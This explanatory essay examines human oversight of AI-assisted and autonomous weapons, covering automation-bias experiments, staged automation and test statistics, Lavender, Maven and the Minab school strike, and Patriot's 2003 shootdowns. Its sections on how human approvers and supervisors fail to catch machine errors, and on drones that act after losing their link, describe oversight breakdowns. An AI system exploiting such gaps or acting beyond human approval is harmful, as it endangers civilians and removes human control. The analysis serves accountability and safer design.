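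Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the older experiments gave people too little chance to learn. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks and no practice. Some participants found out whether their answers were right in only ten of the 74 papers. Experiments with this feedback averaged a small gain over the better partner (0.12), and those without it averaged a small loss (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also gave explanations, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help mainly when people can find out whether it led them to the right answer.

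Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning, and feedback in combat is often both. A crew may never find out whether the vehicle it burned was a launcher. Exercises can give better feedback because the organisers know what every vehicle was. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) wants prototypes to be used in exercises early, with safe distances between soldiers and robots. He also wants developers to train software to do what people can't. A model that finds a few roadside bombs that soldiers would miss is more useful to them than one that finds many obvious ones.

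*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each correct 66 percent of the time. Human-AI teams were more likely to outperform both the person and the AI working alone when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was correct. An operator with confidence scores this reliable would know which targets to check most carefully.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formally sets out when a human-machine team can beat the machine alone. The person must correct more of the machine's errors than they introduce by overruling it when it is right. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers also found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much stronger AI makes people less willing to correct it.

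In attacks, though, hitting the wrong target and sparing a real one aren't equally serious errors. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as launchers, but ten of them are lorries. An operator rejects six of the lorries, but also rejects eight real launchers. The operator has raised the total number of mistakes from ten to 12, but has cut the number of lorries attacked from ten to four. Whether that is worth letting eight launchers go depends on what the launchers do next and who is in the lorries. This is the best reply gradualists have to the experiments, and it supports giving people a veto more than it supports having them pick the targets.

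### How much evidence can one stage give?

Gradualists also argue that each stage tests the machine before the next one raises the stakes. How good the test is depends partly on the number of trials. After n independent trials with no failures, there is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a machine that fails with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of n clean trials in a row, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3).

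| Clean trials | Failure rate below about | Failures that rate would allow in 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

A unit that ran ten realistic trials a week would need nearly six years to reach 3,000. If the machine failed once, the unit would need about 4,700 trials for the same assurance. Even a good result can mislead, as Scharre points out, because a weapon might encounter friendly forces millions of times in a major war. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking them at each encounter, a million encounters would mean about 100 attacks on its own side.

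Automating in steps reduces the assurance needed at the start, because a small deployment needs less than a large one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses airliners as an example. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had by then made more than 62 million. On the first day, it is enough to be confident about the first six months, when only a few aircraft will be in service. If those months are safe, they support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues have since worked out a version for self-driving cars, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises.

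However, a weapon's second six months may differ from its first more than an airliner's do. An enemy who notices how a drone recognises launchers will start disguising them as lorries, or lorries as launchers. The 3/n rule covers only the conditions in the trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) analyses this problem for a self-driving car that moves to a new city or gets new software. The miles driven before the change count in full only if it is certain that the car will be at least as safe afterwards. Otherwise, it needs more miles under the new conditions. New software, a new region or a new enemy trick can each create the same problem for a weapon.

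The trials also have to be independent. If ten drones with identical software fly past the same lorry on the same afternoon, that is closer to one trial than ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, for nuclear reactor protection systems, that a long run of tests without a failure could mean that the software has no faults or that the tests all repeat one another. Each trial must also give the machine a chance to fail, so a flight over empty desert doesn't count as a test of whether a drone can tell buses from launchers.

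### Success with a human approver

A good record from a stage in which people approved every attack is the hardest evidence to apply to the next stage. Suppose a drone unit carries out 3,000 strikes and hits no civilian vehicles. By the 3/n rule, the rate for crew and software together is probably below 1 in 1,000. But the software had proposed 3,300 targets, and the crews rejected 300, which don't appear in the strike record. If investigators find that 60 of those were civilian vehicles, the software alone would have attacked at least 60, or about one in 55 of its choices.

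Crews also affect which cases the software handles. They choose where to fly, avoid crowded roads and turn back in bad weather, so the software may never be used in the conditions where it would perform worst. The record may also omit errors that the crews approved, especially if they have automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

A better test is to run the software unarmed beside human crews. It receives the same video and logs which vehicle it would attack and when, without showing the crew. Investigators then compare its choices with the crew's and with any later evidence. They need to check some of the cases where the software and crew agreed as well as the disagreements, since both may have been wrong. These checks let them measure the software's own error rate, which they cannot do using strikes that a human had to approve.

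Even this has gaps. The software sees only what the crew points the camera at, unless it has its own drone. It also never fires, so it never has to deal with what follows a first strike, such as smoke, people running and other drivers abandoning their vehicles. A force can test some of that with live firing on a range, though not against a real enemy.

### Going back a step

An early stage is fairly easy to reverse. A force that has let a weapon select its own targets can go back to having crews approve each one, sometimes by changing a setting, as with C-RAM. Massie (2016), in *Autonomy and the Future Force*, compares the first stages to flying with a novice, whose instructor begins with strict commands and allows more freedom as the novice gains experience. Massie, a Royal Air Force officer, expects restrictions on machines to loosen just as gradually, and most slowly near the enemy, where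 the surroundings are least predictable.

He also identifies the main difficulty, which is that a person who has to take over from a machine in an emergency needs all the skill and awareness that the job would take without the machine. Crews who have only watched a screen for three years may have lost both, and a force that has disbanded its crews can't immediately restore them. A rival's progress may also make any step back from automation look dangerous.

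Gradualists can answer that a force should keep and train its old crews until the new stage has been shown to work. But the force then pays for both crews and machines, which removes much of the saving that made automation attractive. The US Air Force would in effect be doing this as long as its CCAs add to its crewed fighters rather than replace them.

### Someone to answer for the attack

When a person approves each attack, investigators know whom to question first. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody could reasonably be blamed. Gradualists can say that this problem doesn't arise in their early stages, because a person still approves each attack.

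An operator who had only four seconds and a blurred picture is easy to identify as the person responsible, but may deserve less blame than whoever decided that four seconds was enough. A staged programme can record who approved each stage and on what evidence, so that the officials who loosened the limits can also be held responsible.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, disputes Sparrow's premise. He thinks we already understand the morality of war well enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), likewise says responsibility would fall on the operator in some cases and a defence contractor in others. If they are right, a force could hold people to account without anyone approving each shot, and the argument supports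 keeping good records more than it supports automating in steps.

### More machines without one big bet

Buying in steps also lets a force grow before it depends on untested software. If the US Air Force added 500 CCA drones to its current crewed fighters and a software fault grounded every drone, it would still have those fighters. That is an advantage over replacing the fighters, as long as commanders haven't made plans that fail without the drones.

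Copies of one program can all fail together. Scharre's worst case is a fault or a hack that turns many autonomous weapons on their own side at once. A force with ten thousand identical drones depends on one program, however gradually it bought them. Using several programs from different suppliers would spread the risk, and so would updating a few drones at a time. But each extra program needs its own failure-free trials, and a force that struggles to run 3,000 for one program would find it even harder to run 9,000 for three.

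### What a staged programme needs

Automating in steps requires conditions for entering each stage, limits on where, when and against what the machine may act, a rule for stopping, and a way to return to the previous stage. The table gives an invented example for a drone that hunts rocket launchers.

| Stage | Entry condition | Limits | When to stop, and what to go back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software logs its choices, unarmed | Range tests with decoys and civilian vehicles | No weapon aboard | If it chooses a civilian vehicle, engineers fix the fault and the count restarts |
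| A person approves each attack | 3,000 varied, independent choices with no civilian vehicle among them | One district, launchers only | After one wrongful attack, or too many rejected proposals, it flies unarmed again |
| A person supervises and can stop an attack | New unarmed trials against the enemy's latest decoys, and tests showing supervisors can intervene in time | A zone without civilians, two hours at a time, launchers only | After a wrongful attack or an intervention that comes too late, crews approve each attack again |

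The limits have to cover what a drone may do if it loses its radio link, and Scharre distinguishes three settings for this. A fail-safe drone attacks only targets that people have already approved and can't use lethal force to defend itself. A fail-dangerous drone may also shoot back if attacked, and a fail-deadly drone keeps looking for new targets. Jamming a fail-deadly drone would therefore skip all the remaining stages of automation at once.

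Officials should set the stop rule before deployment, because later there will always be a reason to excuse a bad result. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a modest example of an aircraft that uses machine learning to taxi. The system must switch that software off when it performs badly, and no more than two of those switch-offs may fail over ten taxi runs. The paper also considers an operator who later relaxes a safeguard to get more use out of the runway. The change can look acceptable by one measure, but in the example it makes a sideways runway overrun at least ten times as likely. A stop rule therefore has to cover gradual loosening of safeguards as well as accidents.

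Somebody also has to enforce these rules. Formal weapon reviews can check the entry conditions, but a stop rule has to work during a war, even when commanders want to keep their drones. The US Navy shows that armed forces can be this disciplined. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then began SUBSAFE, a safety programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that every service and country could match this with autonomous weapons.

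A programme can stop before its last stage. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks more data won't solve this problem, so a force could complete every stage at sea but stop at the human approval stage in a city.

### The case for going faster

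Some critics think that automating in steps does more harm than it prevents. A post on the Blog of the APA argues that if autonomous weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, there would be strong moral reasons to use them, partly because fewer soldiers and drone pilots would have to live with having killed. Ryseff, who supports limits on early trials, warns that waiting for mature AI could leave American soldiers having to catch up during combat. Also, if an enemy changes its decoys every month, a year-long trial describes conditions that no longer exist.

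But the moral argument depends on the weapons being reliable, which someone has to establish. Testing is harder against an enemy who adapts quickly, but that doesn't make untested software any safer.

The argument for speed is strongest in defence against missiles. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automated defences that can fire under human supervision. These defences protect crewed ships, bases and vehicles, attack objects rather than people, and have operators close enough to disable them by hand. A force can automate weapons like these quickly and take longer to automate the rest.

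### The case for a fixed prohibition

Others think the steps are the danger. Each looks small compared with the last, and advocates of the next one can cite a good record, even if that record depended on human approval. Under a prohibition, nobody has to judge correctly when the evidence is good enough to take another step. Horowitz recounts in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition in 2015 in an appeal that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed.

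The usual objection to a ban is that nobody has agreed on what to prohibit. *Taming Killer Robots* quotes a complaint that campaigners called for a ban before there was any consensus on how to define the weapons. A broad ban could cover the radar-hunting Harpy and perhaps some missile defences. Compliance would also be hard to verify by inspecting the weapons, as the Altius shows.

A narrower prohibition avoids part of this. Scharre considers the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best", because asking for approval takes little time when the targets are on foot. A state could rule those weapons out permanently and still go step by step with weapons that attack missiles and radars.

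## What can go wrong when a person must approve each attack?

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects well against a machine that starts shooting on its own. If the software mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher, it cannot fire until a person approves the attack. That person may also notice things nobody designed the software to detect, such as a funeral procession passing a rocket launcher, or its crew climbing out with their hands up.

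This protection depends on the approver having enough time, information and authority to refuse.

### How often do people accept bad advice?

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, can lead people to act on bad advice, as when an operator approves an attack on a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a launcher. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

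*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice when identifying military aircraft. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds and the picture hid some of the features they needed. After they answered, an adviser gave an opinion, and they could keep or change their answer.

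The study had nine conditions. In eight, the adviser was either a human analyst or an AI, was described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and was either right or wrong. In the ninth, participants got no advice.

Reliance on the AI rose with knowledge of AI and then fell. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew a little more and dropped to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. Telling participants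 that the AI was thoroughly tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop from 25 to 16 percent shows that knowledgeable people relied on the AI less, but not that they made fewer mistakes. Some separate evidence suggests that they also used it better. Among people with low confidence in their own answers, the accuracy of their changes rose from around 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

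The bigger problem is that the participants were members of the public who did little better than chance. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Taking advice is often sensible for someone who is guessing. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who would do this job, because there is no reason to expect the two groups to perform differently.

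A later study suggests that military cadets follow bad AI advice less often than civilians do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. In rounds where the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the bad advice 8.3 percent of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one.

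The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex. But the study can't establish that military training caused it, because West Point selects its students and the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also volunteers working at a computer for a small amount of course credit, without the fatigue or workload of an operator who has been awake for 30 hours and has several hundred more targets to review.

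Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a program's errors as the program improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program wrongly nominates 100 targets in every 1,000 and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. If an upgrade halves the errors to 50, but reviewers now trust the program more and catch only 15, then 35 get through.

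### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

People can also reject a machine's output when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high as a measure of distrust. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, about the number of easier rounds in which they got any AI advice, so it seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change.

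On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

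The Navy's investigation found that the captain, with only minutes to decide, relied on mistaken reports from his crew rather than overruling data he knew was correct. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told him it was descending, and one had reported a military code. The consoles displayed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

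People on the Vincennes were already making the decision to attack, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing. A display that made the aircraft's climb obvious might have helped. The case also suggests that automation bias doesn't explain every bad approval, since the crew would have done better to trust the recorded data more.

### Lavender

The best-known dispute over how carefully people check a machine's targets concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Abraham (2024), citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight.

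They described software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many of a militant's supposed characteristics the person shared. Fortune (2024) reports, but could not verify, their claims that the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point and that the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One source said he would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

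If that account is right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. An officer who confirms only that a target is a man can catch a woman whom the software has listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant, however long the officer spends.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the tool was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports the military's position that the computer-driven data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

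Later reporting has cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think early accounts that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required.

An officer who has the time and evidence to reject a bad target but trusts the software instead is showing automation bias. If commanders have decided that one wrong name in ten is acceptable, an officer who approves the list is following policy, and training that officer to be more sceptical won't do much good. Such a policy would do little to excuse the mistaken approvals. The 10 percent figure still comes from the anonymous sources.

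### What would a longer check cost?

We can still use the disputed figures to work out how much more time a better check would take. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. The review times below are arithmetic, but the catch rates are assumptions, because nobody has published real ones.

| | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
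| Assumed share of wrong targets caught | 30% | 80% |
| Wrong targets caught | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong targets approved | 70 | 20 |

One person can do the quick review in a morning and part of an afternoon, while the long review takes 21 people an eight-hour shift. On these assumptions, the long review takes about 161 more hours of work and catches 50 more wrong targets, or a little over three hours for each person wrongly marked for death. A force that can pay for the bombs can usually provide the staff time for the longer review.

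Checking takes longer as the list grows. At ten minutes each, 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or about 37 shifts for the same 21 people. Some of the early checks would be out of date by the end, and a commander under pressure would be tempted to shorten the later ones.

The long review might also be less effective than the table assumes. More time helps when the reviewer has other evidence to examine, but ten minutes with the same phone records and score may add very little to 20 seconds with them. If the catch rate stayed at 30 percent, the force would spend the extra 161 hours and still approve 70 wrong targets.

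### Choices the approver never sees

Software can make much of the decision before the approver sees anything. Suppose it examines 5,000 vehicles and presents the 50 it rates most likely to be launchers. The officer can reject any of the 50 but will probably never look at the other 4,950, even though some may be better targets, further from anyone's home. The order of the list also matters, because an officer with time to review only 20 will start at the top.

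The American example is the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. If an officer is shown two bombs to choose from, the officer may compare them and forget to consider whether to bomb the building at all.

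Maven also reduces the number of people who handle the evidence. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed over 2,000 support staff. That leaves far fewer people who might recognise a street, remember an old report or question why a naval base has a playground.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In October an official said it was still under way, although others said it had been nearly complete for months. Most public information about AI's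 role comes from unnamed officials.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

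Early accounts played down AI. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* cites officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In September, however, Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. The over-reliance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, was that some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the attack, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

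None of this establishes that AI chose the school or decided to attack it, a point that The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also stresses. The reported error is closer to the second kind of automation bias, in which people assume that nothing is wrong because a machine gives no warning. Staff seem to have thought that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, but its maker says the software was never meant to do this.

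Other safeguards failed as well. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no one from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which had faced staff cuts, reviewed the site. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used it.

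An approver who saw only the out-of-date database entry would have had little reason to object to the strike on the Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point about the human reviewers, who needed to compare new satellite photographs with old ones to see the added walls and separate entrance. Additional approvers would probably have made the same mistake if they had relied on the same entry.

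### When the radio link fails

Unless the approver is next to the weapon, approval also depends on a radio link. The link has to carry a usable picture one way and a decision the other, and an enemy will try to jam both. Even when the link works, the picture can arrive late. With a two-second delay, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour is 33 metres ahead of where it appears on the screen.

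The link between an operator and a drone often fails near the target, where jammers are strongest. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a parked lorry and the drone loses contact one kilometre away. At 100 kilometres an hour, it needs another 36 seconds to arrive. If it has terminal guidance, it can finish the attack, but if a family walks up to the lorry in that time, the operator can't see them or call the drone off. The attack still counts as having a human in the loop because a person approved the target.

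The force could instead program its drones to abort an attack when the link fails. That protects the family, but lets the enemy defeat every attack with a good jammer. In Ukraine, both sides have partly solved this by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, but its weight limits what the drone can carry, and it can snag or break.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

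Requiring approval makes it easy to blame the approver for other people's decisions, because it leaves one name beside each attack. Suppose an officer approves 180 targets an hour because a commander has allowed 20 seconds for each, and one of the targets turns out to be a school. The log will record that the officer pressed the button, but it may not record who set the pace, who cut the staff who used to check for schools, or what happened to the last officer who asked for more time.

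When officials blame humans rather than AI for such an attack, they don't say which humans. In the Minab case, those responsible could include the people who maintained the database, the commanders who approved the target and the officials who cut the civilian-protection teams. The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 seems to have been right, but the system didn't pass the warning on.

Some approvers deserve the blame they get, though, such as an officer who had a recent photograph and ten minutes to look at it, but didn't. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify a target can serve as evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

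### Better checks

Independent evidence is the most promising remedy, because it can catch errors that the software and the reviewer would otherwise share. To check a building, a reviewer might use a new satellite image, a public map and a call to someone who knows the town. It also helps if reviewers write down what they think they are looking at before they see the software's label. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software were less dependable, and could increase misplaced trust if they were oversimplified or very demanding.

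Some of this checking can be automated. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. Zee News, citing an unnamed source, reports that the tools have already found some anomalies. A program that compares every target with a public map could also be cheap and useful. But staff reportedly assumed that the old version of Maven was catching stale intelligence, and they may trust the new one even more. Someone still has to know which errors the tools look for and which they can't find.

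Limiting the number of targets a force can approve is simpler. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts and spending ten minutes on each target can approve at most 480 a day. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Commanders would dislike such a cap. Their objection would be reasonable for mobile launchers, which may drive away while awaiting approval, but much weaker for buildings. The school in Minab had been there for years, so there was time to check it before the war began.

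Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration calling for training to reduce automation bias. Such training probably helps, but the evidence for it is limited. The cadets' results are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that a particular course makes experienced targeting staff catch more errors in a real operation. Training also can't help a reviewer whose only source of information is wrong.

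Bad approvals would be easier to detect if approvers had to record their reasons. Militaries could require them to name one piece of evidence for the attack other than the software's score. Busy approvers will start pasting in the same sentence, but approval times are harder to disguise. If one reviewer has approved 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours, about 20 seconds each, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without reading the reasons. The log should also record who set the time limit and the acceptable error rate.

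A force could go further and measure the catch rate that the table above had to assume. Airport security already does something similar, with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could plant 50 false targets among 1,000 real nominations, with a separate safeguard to remove them before they reach a weapon. If reviewers caught only 15, their commander would know that about 70 percent of such errors were getting through, and could slow the work down or stop it before a mistaken attack exposed the problem.

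## What can go wrong when a person supervises and can intervene?

Checking a target properly can take ten minutes, and a ship under missile attack may have less than one. So armed forces let some defensive weapons select and fire at targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. The weapon doesn't have to wait for approval, but it will fire even when the operator is confused or unsure.

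### Thirty seconds to defend a ship

If a ship's radar detects a missile 27 kilometres away and the missile flies at 900 metres a second, it will hit the ship in 30 seconds. The crew has less time than that to decide, because an interceptor needs time to reach the missile. The timeline below assumes that the interceptor also averages 900 metres a second, that software needs four seconds to classify the missile, and that the captain wants to destroy the missile at least nine kilometres away.

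| Seconds after detection | Missile's distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 km | Radar detects the missile |
| 4 | 23.4 km | Software classifies it as hostile |
| 10 | 18 km | Last chance to fire and still hit it 9 km out |
| 20 | 9 km | An interceptor fired at ten seconds meets it |
| 30 | 0 km | The missile hits the ship if nothing has stopped it |

An operator who has to approve the shot has six seconds to do it, or little more than a second per missile if five arrive together.

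In a supervised mode, the software fires after four seconds and the interceptor meets the missile 13 seconds later, almost 12 kilometres out. If the crew can abort the interceptor in flight, as Patriot crews can, the supervisor has those 13 seconds to do so. Supervision can therefore give a person more time to correct a mistake than approval would, but not with guns, because nobody can stop a shell after it is fired.

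The figure of at least 30 countries with supervised defences comes from Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and includes countries still developing them. They noted that a supervisor may be too late to prevent the first wrong shot but can stop the weapon from firing again. That count is more than ten years old, and newer sources count other things. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) is organised by weapon, and CSIS's *Patriot* lists 18 countries that operate that one system.

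### How Patriot got its automatic mode

The best-documented failures of supervision happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of what went wrong.

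Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that an engineer told him the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little by comparison. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly planes. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

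The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic operation. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to handle each step. The Army was delighted with the results. Hawley heard stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automatic operation. By his account he "got nowhere", and the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

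### The Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Patriot consoles show the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so nothing on the screen looked like a plane. The battery sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply.

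The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its crew therefore had poor information about what else was in the sky.

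The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The British inquiry thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq had.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile, though they may be measured from different moments. If the Ministry's figure is right, the crew had time to wait. The inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

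It is also unclear how automatic the shot was. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which sounds more like approval than supervision. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calls Patriot operations in the war "largely automatic". A crew that fires whenever the computer identifies a threat adds little protection, whether its role is to approve shots or to supervise them.

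### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A second battery, closer to the front, soon reported a missile too and judged that it was heading for them and the troops they were defending. Each report made everyone more confident in the others, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The second report was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

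The tactical director at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near its supposed target, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found an F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and hit it. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, was killed on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

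Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. According to US Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, however, operators mistook White's jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Both accounts could describe the same order, since an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

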